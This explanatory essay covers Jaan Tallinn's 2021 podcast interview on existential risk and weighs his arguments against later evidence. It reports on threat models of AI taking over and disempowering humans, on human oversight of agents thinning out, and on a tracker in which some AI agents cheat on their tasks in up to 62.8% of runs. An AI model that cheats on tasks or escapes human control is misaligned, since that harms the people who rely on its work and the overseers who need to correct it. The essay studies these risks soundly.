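# Jaan Tallinn on avoiding civilizational pitfalls: the 2021 Future of Life Institute Podcast interview

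## The 2021 interview and why Tallinn ranks AI first among existential risks

*Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* is a podcast interview of about 87 minutes, released on 21 April 2021 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, tells the host, Lucas Perry, which dangers he thinks could end human civilisation and how he uses his time and money to address them.

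Tallinn trained in theoretical physics, worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa and became a founding engineer of Skype. Skype made him rich enough to invest in young companies, including the AI developers DeepMind and Anthropic, and to fund AI safety research. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute itself. A university biography, LCFI's *Jaan Tallinn*, also lists a seat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. Perry was therefore interviewing a founder of his own employer. He seldom pressed Tallinn and left most of the claims below unchallenged.

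OpenAI had released GPT-3, a program that continues a piece of text, the year before the interview. ChatGPT, which brought a successor of GPT-3 to the general public, came out nineteen months after the interview, so Tallinn was arguing about a technology that few listeners had used.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future potential. Tallinn counts a stable worldwide dictatorship as one. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work.

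### Barely able to build it

Perry began by asking what humanity most needs to improve. Tallinn wished for more intelligence, and his reason underlies much of what he said later. He thinks humans are just above the minimum ability needed to build a superintelligence, since a much more intelligent species would probably have built one already. He added that an unaligned AI is plausibly easier to build than an aligned one, so a species barely able to build a superintelligence will tend to build an unaligned one.

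To make the argument more exact, let *a* be the ability needed to build a superintelligence of any kind, and *b* the greater ability needed to build an aligned one. If the builders' ability grows at a rate *r*, there is a period of length (*b* − *a*)/*r* in which the only superintelligence they can build is an unaligned one. Smarter humans and better tools would shorten that period, and restraint would get people through it without an accident. Tallinn called this increasing the margin of error, in the engineering sense of how much can fail before the whole structure does.

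The gap between *a* and *b* is open to dispute. Companies struggle to sell a system that ignores its users, so much alignment work also improves the product, which narrows the gap. But a system that obeys people who can check and correct it gives only limited evidence about how a system they cannot check would behave. Tallinn also assumes that developers get only one chance with the first superintelligence. If they encounter milder forms of the same failures in weaker systems and learn from them, they may reach *b* sooner than he suggests. He did not discuss this possibility, which is probably the most important omission in his argument.

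Elon Musk has presented the brain implants made by his company Neuralink as a way to increase the bandwidth between humans and machines. Tallinn agreed that the bandwidth is low but thinks that raising it would only expose a far larger bottleneck, the speed of human thought. He said humans are a million to a billion times slower than AI, and repeated the economist Robin Hanson's quip about making horses competitive with cars by giving them stronger ropes. Tallinn thinks only uploads, meaning human minds copied into software and run faster, would close the gap, and he doubts that anyone will manage those before someone builds AI from scratch.

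His figure fits the difference in hardware speed, because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and chips switch billions of times, but it overstates the difference in finished work. Language models write between tens and a few thousand words a second, and a quick typist writes about one, so the observed gap is nearer a thousand than a million. That gap is still far too wide for a faster connection to the brain to close.

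### The ranking

Tallinn's top three existential risks are AI, synthetic biology and unknown unknowns, in that order. He had given the same list a year earlier to the physicist Steve Hsu, in Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*. He chooses where to work using a test from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The test is whether a problem is important, tractable (so that effort makes a difference) and neglected. He said AI scores much higher than anything else. This approach fits his general outlook. Krakovna (2015), in *Jaan Tallinn on existential risks*, quoted him as a "convinced consequentialist" who looks for the areas where his marginal impact is highest.

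Neglectedness is the most dated part of this argument, because people now spend much more money and time on AI risk. *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024) describes a large rise in public awareness of the dangers of AI and a shift in government policy towards regulating it.

Tallinn ranks synthetic biology second because he considers the risk plausible and urgent. Human designers can set out to make something lethal, whereas evolution changes organisms in small steps, cannot plan ahead, and wipes out other species only by accident. Tallinn admitted that he knows far less about biology than computing, and said he had not heard a strong argument that a species-ending pathogen is impossible. The lack of such an argument leaves the possibility open but is little evidence of how large the danger is.

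He leaves third place open because AI and synthetic biology are both less than a century old as ideas, and the next century may well produce another comparable risk. Perry objected, suggesting that evolution might have stumbled on any easy discovery that could destroy everything, and that more devastating technologies should be harder to reach. Tallinn replied that evolution never found radio or, as far as he knew, chemical explosives. Difficulty also depends on what people have already built. A quantum computer was impossible two hundred years ago and is barely possible now.

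Tallinn does not include nuclear war or climate change among the three risks, though he considers neither minor. He noted that he was speaking from the city of Tallinn, which he expects to be high on the nuclear target lists. But he thinks that somewhere between a thousand and a few million people would plausibly survive even a nuclear winter, enough to rebuild. He called climate change very plausibly existential, but probably not within ten or even fifty years. Both judgements draw on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing all of it is far greater than the remaining 1%, because extinction also removes everyone who would have lived later.

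Tallinn deferred on the numbers to Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Tallinn recalled a figure of about 1% or less for nuclear war, but Ord's estimate is 0.1%. The table takes its figures for engineered pandemics and total risk from *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), and the rest from *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020), which takes them from the book.

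| Risk | Tallinn's rank | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 2 | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 3 | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | outside the top three | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | outside the top three | 1 in 1,000 |
| All risks together | | 1 in 6 |

Ord's order matches Tallinn's, but this is weak confirmation because Tallinn had read Ord's book and trusted him. Ord warned that each number could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors that large in both figures could shrink the ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk from 100 to about 11 or raise it to 900, so AI would still rank well ahead of nuclear war. AI's lead over engineered pandemics is less certain, because threefold errors in both figures could reverse the order. Aird thought even a factor of three was surprisingly confident for such a subject.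 He also noted that Ord never says exactly which disasters "unaligned AI" covers, so the 1 in 10 estimate may or may not include a dictator using an obedient system.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions) estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Both groups ranked AI as the greatest risk, at 3% for the specialists and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The specialists also agreed with Tallinn that engineered pathogens are a greater risk than nuclear war, putting them at 1% and 0.55%. The superforecasters reversed that order, with nuclear war at 0.074% and engineered pathogens at 0.01%.

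### LA-602 and the burning atmosphere

Tallinn called nuclear weapons humanity's first existential risk. From the mid-1930s to the mid-1940s, nobody knew whether the planet would survive a nuclear detonation. He cited the Manhattan Project report LA-602 as the first existential risk research. He recalled that the scientists found a threefold margin of safety, then got their next important calculation wrong, on the yield of a thermonuclear bomb. He warned twice that his memory might be wrong.

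The worry that a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere was real, but the dates need correcting. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Edward Teller raised it at Berkeley in 1942. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the fusion might release enough energy to spread. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set down the reasoning in LA-602 in 1946, so the report could not have been the basis for clearing the first test in July 1945. In an interview reproduced in *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, Bethe agreed that when he saw the explosion, he had been completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite.

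The three physicists compared the rate at which hot air produces energy through the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with the rate at which it loses energy as its electrons radiate X-rays, which escape because the atmosphere is transparent to them. Their "safety factor" is the rate of loss divided by the rate of production, and while it stays above 1 the reaction dies out. The factor falls as the temperature rises. Its lowest value is only about 1.6, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, so Tallinn's figure of 3 overstated the safety margin. However, the physicists chose pessimistic assumptions throughout, and only bombs much larger than those then under consideration could have reached such temperatures. Measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s later showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than they had assumed.

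A factor of three does appear in the other half of Tallinn's story. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that American scientists predicted a yield of 5 megatons for the Castle Bravo test of 1954 and got three times as much, because they had wrongly treated one isotope of lithium as inert. The two calculations concern different quantities, so one cannot compare the error of 3 directly with the margin of 1.6. Ord instead argues that when everyone's life is at stake, the chance of a major mistake in the calculation ought to be below 1%, and that the same community made such a mistake a few years later on a problem it had studied for longer. Wartime secrecy had also kept outside reviewers away from the original work.

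The episode is useful to Tallinn's case mainly as a contrast. The physicists understood the mechanism well and could express their margin as a ratio. Tallinn argues for a wider margin with AI, but his argument includes no way to measure the present one.

### Does solving AI solve the rest?

Tallinn's most ambitious reason for putting AI first is that it is the only "meta technology" on the list. If humanity gets AI right, the other risks become manageable, because a superintelligence on humanity's side could help with all of them. Making synthetic biology safe, by contrast, would still leave the danger from AI.

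Surviving the century takes three things: no other catastrophe before superintelligence arrives, a superintelligence that turns out well, and no other catastrophe afterwards. As a product of probabilities,

$$P_{\text{survive}} = P_{\text{before}} \times P_{\text{AI}} \times P_{\text{after}}$$

Aligned AI raises the second and third terms but not the first. A pandemic that came before aligned AI would affect the first term. How much this matters depends on how long superintelligence takes to arrive. If one spreads Ord's 1 in 30 risk for engineered pandemics evenly over the century, it comes to about 0.3% in ten years and 1.7% in fifty, compared with 10% for AI. Those numbers support Tallinn's ranking, and the case for it is stronger the sooner he expects superintelligence.

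The argument relies heavily on the even spread, though. AI that helps people design organisms could raise the biological risk in the years before anyone has solved alignment. Perry asked about AI and pathogen engineering, but Tallinn's answer was about human designers and evolution. A pandemic too small to threaten extinction could also matter. It might slow the building of computers and leave more time to solve alignment, or it might sour relations between countries that need to agree about AI. Tallinn hoped that COVID-19, which he called a "minimum viable global catastrophe", would at least teach people to take rare disasters seriously, but Perry worried that it had not been bad enough to do that.

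Getting AI "right" must also mean more than alignment if it is to make the other risks manageable, because a system aligned with its user will help a user who wants a weapon. Someone also has to control who gives the orders. The reverse half of the claim is too strong as well. Defences against pandemics would close one route by which a hostile AI could kill people, and the international cooperation that Tallinn wants against races in AI would work equally well against nuclear war. The claim holds only in a weaker form, that success with AI would probably help more with the other risks than success with them would help with AI.

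### Time measured in computation

Tallinn stood by an earlier remark, quoted by Perry, that the time humanity has left is measured in clock cycles, the basic steps of a computer, rather than in calendar time. People he knew who were training "black boxes" (neural networks whose inner workings their makers cannot read) had told him that they saw no diminishing returns from adding computation. Diminishing returns would have suggested that something fundamental was missing and that there was still time. Without them, each improvement in hardware brings the dangerous threshold closer. He allowed that returns might still diminish, but did not expect another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, because AI had become profitable.

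Taken literally, "no diminishing returns" was wrong even in 2021. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's error in predicting text (its loss, $L$) falls with training computation $C$ roughly as $L \propto C^{-0.05}$, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by only about 11%. Tallinn's informants were right in the sense that the paper found no plateau, and the slow, smooth fall in loss went along with large jumps in what the models could do.

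AI capabilities have still not plateaued. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", METR (November 2026) measured the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now 27 hours on new, harder tasks. It doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. In "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026", Epoch AI (November 2026) reported a record score of 174 on its index of general capability, five points above the previous best and ahead of the previous trend of about 14 points a year.

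Both measurements track progress over time, however, while Tallinn's claim was about computation. Progress could be this fast because there were more computers or because methods improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation required for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same result would need about 1/180 as many cycles five years later. The runway is therefore not a fixed number of cycles, because better methods shorten it even when nobody builds a new chip. A freeze on hardware would slow progress without stopping it.

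Tallinn's version also assumes that alignment research moves at human speed while AI capabilities advance at machine speed. To the extent that AI systems can do alignment research, extra computation speeds up that work too. Whether it helps safety as much as it helps capability is unsettled, and the answer affects how much a faster chip shortens the time available for alignment research.

### AI as one more technology

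All of this assumes that superintelligence is the thing to worry about. Tallinn spent two years on the European Commission's expert group, where members fought over that assumption. He described a short-term community, which studies AI that companies and governments already use, and a long-term community, which studies AI that nobody has built yet, such as systems that build further AI beyond easy human control. He said the first group sees AI as just another technology and dismisses the second as captives of science fiction, while the second replies that today's concerns will be irrelevant in a few years or decades. He thought the quarrel wasteful. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reported that Tallinn had given the London company Faculty cryptocurrency worth about 750,000 dollars for work on bias, privacy and transparency in present-day AI, because methods for explaining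 a medical system's output might also make it safer to deploy something smarter than people.

Tallinn's description undersells the opposing view, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to take about as long, because organisations, laws and working habits change slowly even when inventions arrive quickly. They argue that a system can be very capable and still have little power to alter the world unless people grant it. They also reject the comparison behind Tallinn's horse and car. They think AI should be compared with people using tools, including other AI, and that the speed of neurons has never limited such people. They conclude that auditing, monitoring and ordinary security can contain imperfectly aligned systems, and that society should invest in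 resilience rather than relying entirely on getting one invention right.

Long tasks completed in a test are evidence about capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about what happens between capability and use, so METR's numbers do not refute it. The argument is more vulnerable on the question of who gives AI systems power. If competition pushes organisations to hand over decisions faster than they can supervise them, people will have removed the check on AI's power themselves, as Tallinn expects.

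Informed people still disagree widely about extinction risk. Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates the risk at above 10% within a decade, though he judges current models low-risk, the Center for AI Safety (September 2026) reported in "AISN #81". The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 is less than a twenty-fifth of Hubinger's and covers a much longer period. Superforecasters have shown their accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has a track record on questions like this one.

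## AI adoption as delegation, and the competition that drives it

Tallinn expects people to hand AI systems more and more power. He reasons that AI is an automated decision-maker, so adopting it means delegating decisions to it. Unlike a new employee, an AI system is not human, and its competence keeps rising while people stay about as capable as they were. Tallinn called AI "more alien than Alien", after the film. A real alien would probably have evolved, and evolution repeatedly produces some designs, such as eyes. But an AI system does not have to feed itself while it learns, and its designers can rebuild it from scratch.

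Tallinn closed the interview by recommending an exercise called Taboo the Word, in which people stop using a familiar word and write out what it stands for. Under his rule, the sentence "The city is adopting AI in its benefits office" would become "The city is delegating to non-human, increasingly competent machines in its benefits office." The second version makes it more natural to ask which decisions the machines will make, who checks those decisions and whether the city could take them back.

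Tallinn considers this wording fairly neutral, but it is slanted. "Increasingly competent" is true of AI as a field, but the program in the benefits office stays the same until somebody updates it. "Automated decision-maker" is broad enough to include a thermostat. Most of the worry comes from the rising competence, and the evidence supports him on that point. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test in which the company's model Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice held up against the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

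Tallinn also likes the definition because every manager has delegated something and seen it go wrong, so some of what managers have learned may carry over to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the same comparison. It describes a new employee fixing a named fault, a more experienced one investigating a vague problem, and a senior one deciding what is worth working on, and the company tracks how far Claude has progressed through these levels. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority together with responsibility and accountability. The comparison with employees fails on accountability, because a company can give a machine authority but cannot dismiss or sue it.

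### Systems that only answer questions

Perry asked whether the definition fits an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Tallinn said it does, because an oracle still decides which sources to consult, which result to put first and how to put an answer together, and its users act on those choices. To him, an agent (a system that pursues goals through its own actions) is only one kind of decision-maker. He thinks non-agents are clearly safer to delegate to, as long as people can keep them from becoming agents.

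He also prefers systems that don't model humans, such as a program that predicts chemical reactions. His example of the opposite was Facebook's software, whose purpose he described as manipulating its viewers. He borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by collecting rewards, acts on its environment to get more of them. If people are part of that environment, changing them is one way to get more rewards.

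Developers have mostly built systems that model people, contrary to Tallinn's preference. A language model learns by predicting what people write, which requires some model of how people think, and the leading companies now sell such models as agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents work from vague instructions in ordinary language, which leaves them more discretion than older software had. His preference is therefore out of date as general advice. He also did not discuss that a system with no model of people cannot work out what an ambiguous request means or notice that a plan would hurt someone. The advice still makes sense for specialised scientific tools and for deciding what to reward. A company can train a model that understands its users without rewarding it for keeping them online.

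### Who delegates to whom

Critch and Krueger had already published a fuller version of this idea in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). The paper also defines AI systems as automated decision-making units and treats the human relationship to them as delegation. Tallinn called Andrew Critch a friend in the interview, so the match is probably not a coincidence.

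ARCHES adds a list of the human abilities that delegation needs: comprehension (understanding how a system works and what it will do), instruction (telling it what to do) and control (stopping or repairing it when the other two fail). It also distinguishes cases by the number of people and systems involved. One person may delegate to one system, several people may share a system, one person may use many systems, or many people may delegate to many systems at once. Critch and Krueger expect the first case to turn into the last quickly, because owners want to sell copies and rivals want to build their own.

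This matters for Tallinn's argument because systems that each serve their owner well can still do damage together. Critch and Krueger give the example of the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from trading programs run by competing firms. A better-aligned program at any one firm would not obviously have prevented it.

### From competition to machines that do not care

Tallinn argues that organisations delegate to AI to get more done before their competitors do. For now, the harm these organisations can cause is limited because humans in the loop must make or approve a decision before it takes effect. He argues that competition then pushes those people out, until some organisations run without any people. The machines left in charge, in his view, are indifferent to the environment that humans need, which is why people send robots into space and radioactive areas.

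The first step has held up well. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported its figures in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised. Claude produced these ratings by studying a sample of about 15,000 tasks, which a separate copy then graded, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact share.

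AI companies have gained less speed than the amount of work they delegate to AI would suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Companies evidently delegate before they can show a large benefit. This fits Tallinn's account, in which fear of falling behind is enough to drive delegation.

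Tallinn asserted the second step without arguing for it, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason. Companies and states have had to keep people reasonably content because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can strike, refuse or leave. This dependence restrains them only weakly. The same paper cites the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying, all of which was run by humans.

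How the third step is judged depends largely on what counts as having a human in the loop. Decrypt reported that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and Anthropic found no area of its research that Claude ran entirely alone. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google says it will never fully drop human oversight. However, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automated system checked them in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week afterward, and people look at about 50 of those. Humans still choose the goals and review much of the output, but no person approves most individual actions beforehand. There is also pressure to reduce the remaining human involvement. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale,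 2026) describes human review as the next bottleneck now that writing code is fast.

The fourth step combines two claims. Machines do not need breathable air, farmland or mild temperatures, however developers train them. Tallinn noted that a change of 100 degrees is tiny by astronomical standards but would kill everyone. ARCHES makes the same point more carefully, arguing that most possible states of the Earth would be fatal to humans, so a powerful system that changes the planet without special effort to keep it habitable would probably make it uninhabitable.

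Machines will not necessarily be indifferent to people. Humans protect many things they do not need, and models trained on human writing have absorbed a great deal of human concern, which often shows in how they behave. Nobody knows how well that behaviour would survive strong pressure to get results. Gray Swan's "Frontier Hazard Tracker" (December 2026) measured a related behaviour, how often agents cheat on their tasks, across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Cheating on a task is very different from wrecking the atmosphere, but such a wide spread suggests that reliability depends heavily on how a developer builds and trains a model, which "machines do not care" leaves out. The lowest rate is only partly reassuring, since a million runs at 0.8% would still include 8,000 with cheating.

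### An economy that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that things could go badly even if every AI system did what its owner asked and none sought power. They note that the economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. If AI replaces that labour, wages shrink, and so does the buying power that leads companies to make what people want. A government funded by taxes from AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Redistribution would help with incomes, but it would make people depend on a state that no longer needed them.

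Tallinn described something similar in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, a Manifold interview with Hsu from spring 2026. He said he feared a self-sustaining AI, one that maintains and improves its own infrastructure without human help. He asked listeners to picture an AI company that automates one job after another until it replaces the chief executive, and then carries on developing AI. In his scenario, robots build the data centres and later guard them. Data centres compete with farms for land, and the farms lose because AI doesn't need food. He also described a feedback loop in which, as more people lose their jobs, the economy caters to them less and there is more to gain from replacing the remaining workers.

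Tallinn told Hsu that this scenario was probably not very likely, since it needs too many steps, and that he used it because it is easy to understand. He also allowed for a sudden route that doesn't depend on the economy, just as grass doesn't need an economy to grow. Kulveit and colleagues rely much more heavily on the slow route. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind, observing that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption is questionable, because unemployed voters and bankrupt customers might interrupt the progress.

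The two sides disagree about whether people can keep power once nobody needs their work. Pensioners do, through votes and savings, though they live in societies that still need other people's labour. Many governments that live on oil revenue, by contrast, answer very little to their citizens. Neither case is similar enough to settle the question. Tallinn puts so much weight on timing because he thinks people can switch off a system only while it depends on them for electricity and repairs.

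### Why racing pays, and when it stops paying

Tallinn said in 2021 that people are increasingly "slaves to game theory", which would explain why nobody stops even if many of the people involved can see this coming. A made-up example with two developers, A and B, shows what he meant. Each can pause or race, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
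| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and each get 1 when they could have had 3. A promise to pause would not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

Now suppose both sides come to believe that racing is dangerous even for the winner, so that a lone racer expects 2 instead of 4. If its rival pauses, each side expects 3 from pausing and 2 from racing, so it no longer gains by breaking a mutual pause. Spreading concern among researchers could therefore work without anyone becoming less selfish.

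Mutual racing is stable too, however, because pausing alone still pays 0 against 1. What A does depends on how likely A thinks B is to pause. Call that probability *p*. Pausing is the better bet when

$$3p > 2p + (1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With more developers, trust has to be much higher. If five companies decide independently and a pause works only when all of them join, each must be about 84% sure of each of the other four for even odds that all four will join. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, once hoped to avoid the problem by building a large lead and then using it to work on safety. Tallinn told Hsu that the plan failed when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared, since staff and ideas move between companies and keep any one of them from getting far ahead.

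Researchers' opinions can also change the payoffs directly. Tallinn argued that leaders who dismiss the risk find it harder to hire, and took the billions that Mark Zuckerberg spent on AI talent as some evidence. But Meta was also trying to catch up, which would be expensive whatever Zuckerberg believed. Better evidence is that people inside the race say they would prefer the top left corner of the table. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* quotes an OpenAI employee who would probably press a button for a coordinated global slowdown, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model in spring 2026, which Tallinn called the first serious counterexample to his view that companies will not restrain themselves. But a company gives up less by delaying a release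 than by stopping development, so the delay is weak evidence about whether anyone would accept the payoff of 0.

### What could slow the race

In 2021 Tallinn thought institutions were much harder to coordinate than people, so he put his hopes in personal ties. He made friends with engineers in different countries, often in AI companies' kitchens, and introduced them to each other. Friendships like these could raise *p* in the table.

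The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) is the nearest thing to the movement he wanted. More than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies signed it at first, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* puts the number at over 1,350. So concern did spread among researchers at rival companies. But the signatories asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing AI development, which suggests they did not expect to manage it among themselves. They also had influence because their employers still need them, and a company that had automated its research would have far fewer people to sign such a letter.

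Friendships between engineers may matter less when one of them works in China. Tallinn told Hsu that the game has four players: the leading AI companies, the US government, the Chinese government and the rest of the world, which he thinks is failing to pay attention. He leaves out Chinese AI companies because their government can restrain them. If that is right, an engineer in Beijing who shares Tallinn's worries still has to persuade the state. By 2026, Tallinn himself had moved towards building public demand for regulation.

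Tallinn cited the repair of the ozone layer as a precedent for success, and Critch and Krueger also use it as their hopeful case. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 14 years after scientists found that chemicals called CFCs damage ozone. That is fast for a treaty but slow compared with the jump from under 1% to 26% at Anthropic in six months. CFCs were also a small group of products that industry could replace, while nearly every business has some use for AI. Tallinn's later examples fit AI better. Companies could probably have made money from human cloning but did not pursue it, and deliberate effort limited the spread of nuclear weapons. He admitted that these cases were in some ways easier.

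Tallinn's most unusual suggestion was blockchains, shared records that many computers keep in agreement so that nobody has to trust a single keeper. A blockchain could prove that a company promised in March to stay below a limit on computing power. It could not show whether the company kept the promise, because someone has to enter the facts, and the blockchain would preserve false entries too. Rivals considering a pause mainly need to know what is happening inside each other's data centres. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, which deals with that problem more directly.

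Tallinn also hoped for a coalition of AI companies that would publicly refuse to make money by manipulating people and would work on things like curing diseases. He did not mention competition law. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", Associated Press, September 2026). Even without a ruling, the threat of such lawsuits makes it riskier for companies to give each other the assurances that a pause requires. A government could remove much of that risk by setting the rules itself.

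Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, according to "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (The Next Web, November 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts are useful and could build some trust, but a signatory has no more reason than before to expect Google to pause.

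Tallinn's last remedy requires less of rivals. He pictured society as a network of agents of roughly equal ability, which fast and competent non-human agents are now joining. He wanted research on making the network sturdier. Stock exchanges already do a little of this when they halt trading after a sudden fall, which gives people time to catch up with the trading programs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest going further, with faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for ordinary people's interests. They also recognize that companies lose some profit when a rule slows machines down, and that the more they lose, the harder they will try to get around the rule.

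## Investing in AI companies to displace profit-maximising money

Perry asked Tallinn how he could invest in AI companies while fearing what they build, a question Tallinn said he gets often. By April 2023 he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He told Semafor that he wanted to displace "money that doesn't care", meaning to hold shares that would otherwise go to purely profit-seeking investors.

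The case he made in the Future of Life Institute interview has four premises:

1. The companies would find funding anyway. Critics assume that a company he turned down would go without the money, but he thinks it would get the money from someone else.
2. A venture capital firm, which invests other people's money in young companies, must seek profit for those people. An angel investor, who invests their own money, may choose to forgo profit.
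3. Founders who worry about their technology can refuse harmful business, such as a particular military contract, if their shareholders are willing to lose the income.
4. A stake buys access to the researchers, and with it a chance to talk to them about the dangers.

If the companies would get the money anyway, investing does little harm, and the other premises are reasons to think it might do some good. Tallinn relies heavily on founders because he thinks a founder can bring any amount of idealism to a company, whereas later managers have built careers by serving its incentives. So he backs worried founders and looks for co-investors who are also free to lose money.

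### What the law asks of a venture capital firm

Tallinn said venture capitalists are "basically legally obliged" to maximise profit, because their backers, called limited partners, can sue them if they don't. Limited partners include pension funds, banks and endowments. He is right that a fund's managers normally owe their backers a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the backers' interests ahead of their own.

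But the duty is looser than he suggested. Under Delaware law, which governs many American funds, the contract between managers and backers can restrict or remove fiduciary duties, leaving only an obligation of good faith and fair dealing. A fund can therefore announce from the start that it will avoid some businesses or accept lower returns, and some funds do. Courts also rarely overrule an honest business judgement. A manager who supports turning down a weapons contract can usually argue that the scandal from accepting it would have cost more than the contract was worth.

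Pay probably restrains managers more than the law does. They typically keep about a fifth of a fund's profits, and they need satisfied backers to raise the next fund. A manager who gives up a very profitable deal loses income and risks losing backers, even if nobody sues. Tallinn's contrast between the two kinds of investor is therefore more accurate as a claim about incentives than about law. He also admitted that many angels maximise profit even though nothing obliges them to.

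He did not mention Anthropic's legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. They could lawfully refuse a contract even if venture capital firms owned every share, although the shareholders might then try to vote them out.

### DeepMind and the company kitchens

Tallinn's best-known AI investment at the time of the interview was DeepMind. He invested early and served on its board. Google bought the company in 2014 and became its only shareholder. Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that he was pretty sure Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind co-founder, spends a lot of effort on Google's internal politics. Friendly shareholders can protect a founder only while they own the shares, and most successful startups are eventually sold or listed on a stock exchange.

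Tallinn's access to AI companies outlasted his shares in them. He joked that he invests in these companies so that he can hang around in their kitchens and talk about the dangers of AI, and said he had literally done so. Some of his investments were small and served only to get him into these conversations. Over more than ten years he saw AI researchers become much less dismissive, and by 2021 the younger ones readily agreed that alignment was an unsolved problem. He often found them more worried than their bosses.

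He may deserve some credit for that change, but AI also improved a great deal over the same years, and that alone could have worried researchers. He also didn't always need a stake in a company to gain access to its staff. Semafor reported that he offered to support OpenAI's safety research and met regularly with Dario Amodei and others there, but never put money into the company.

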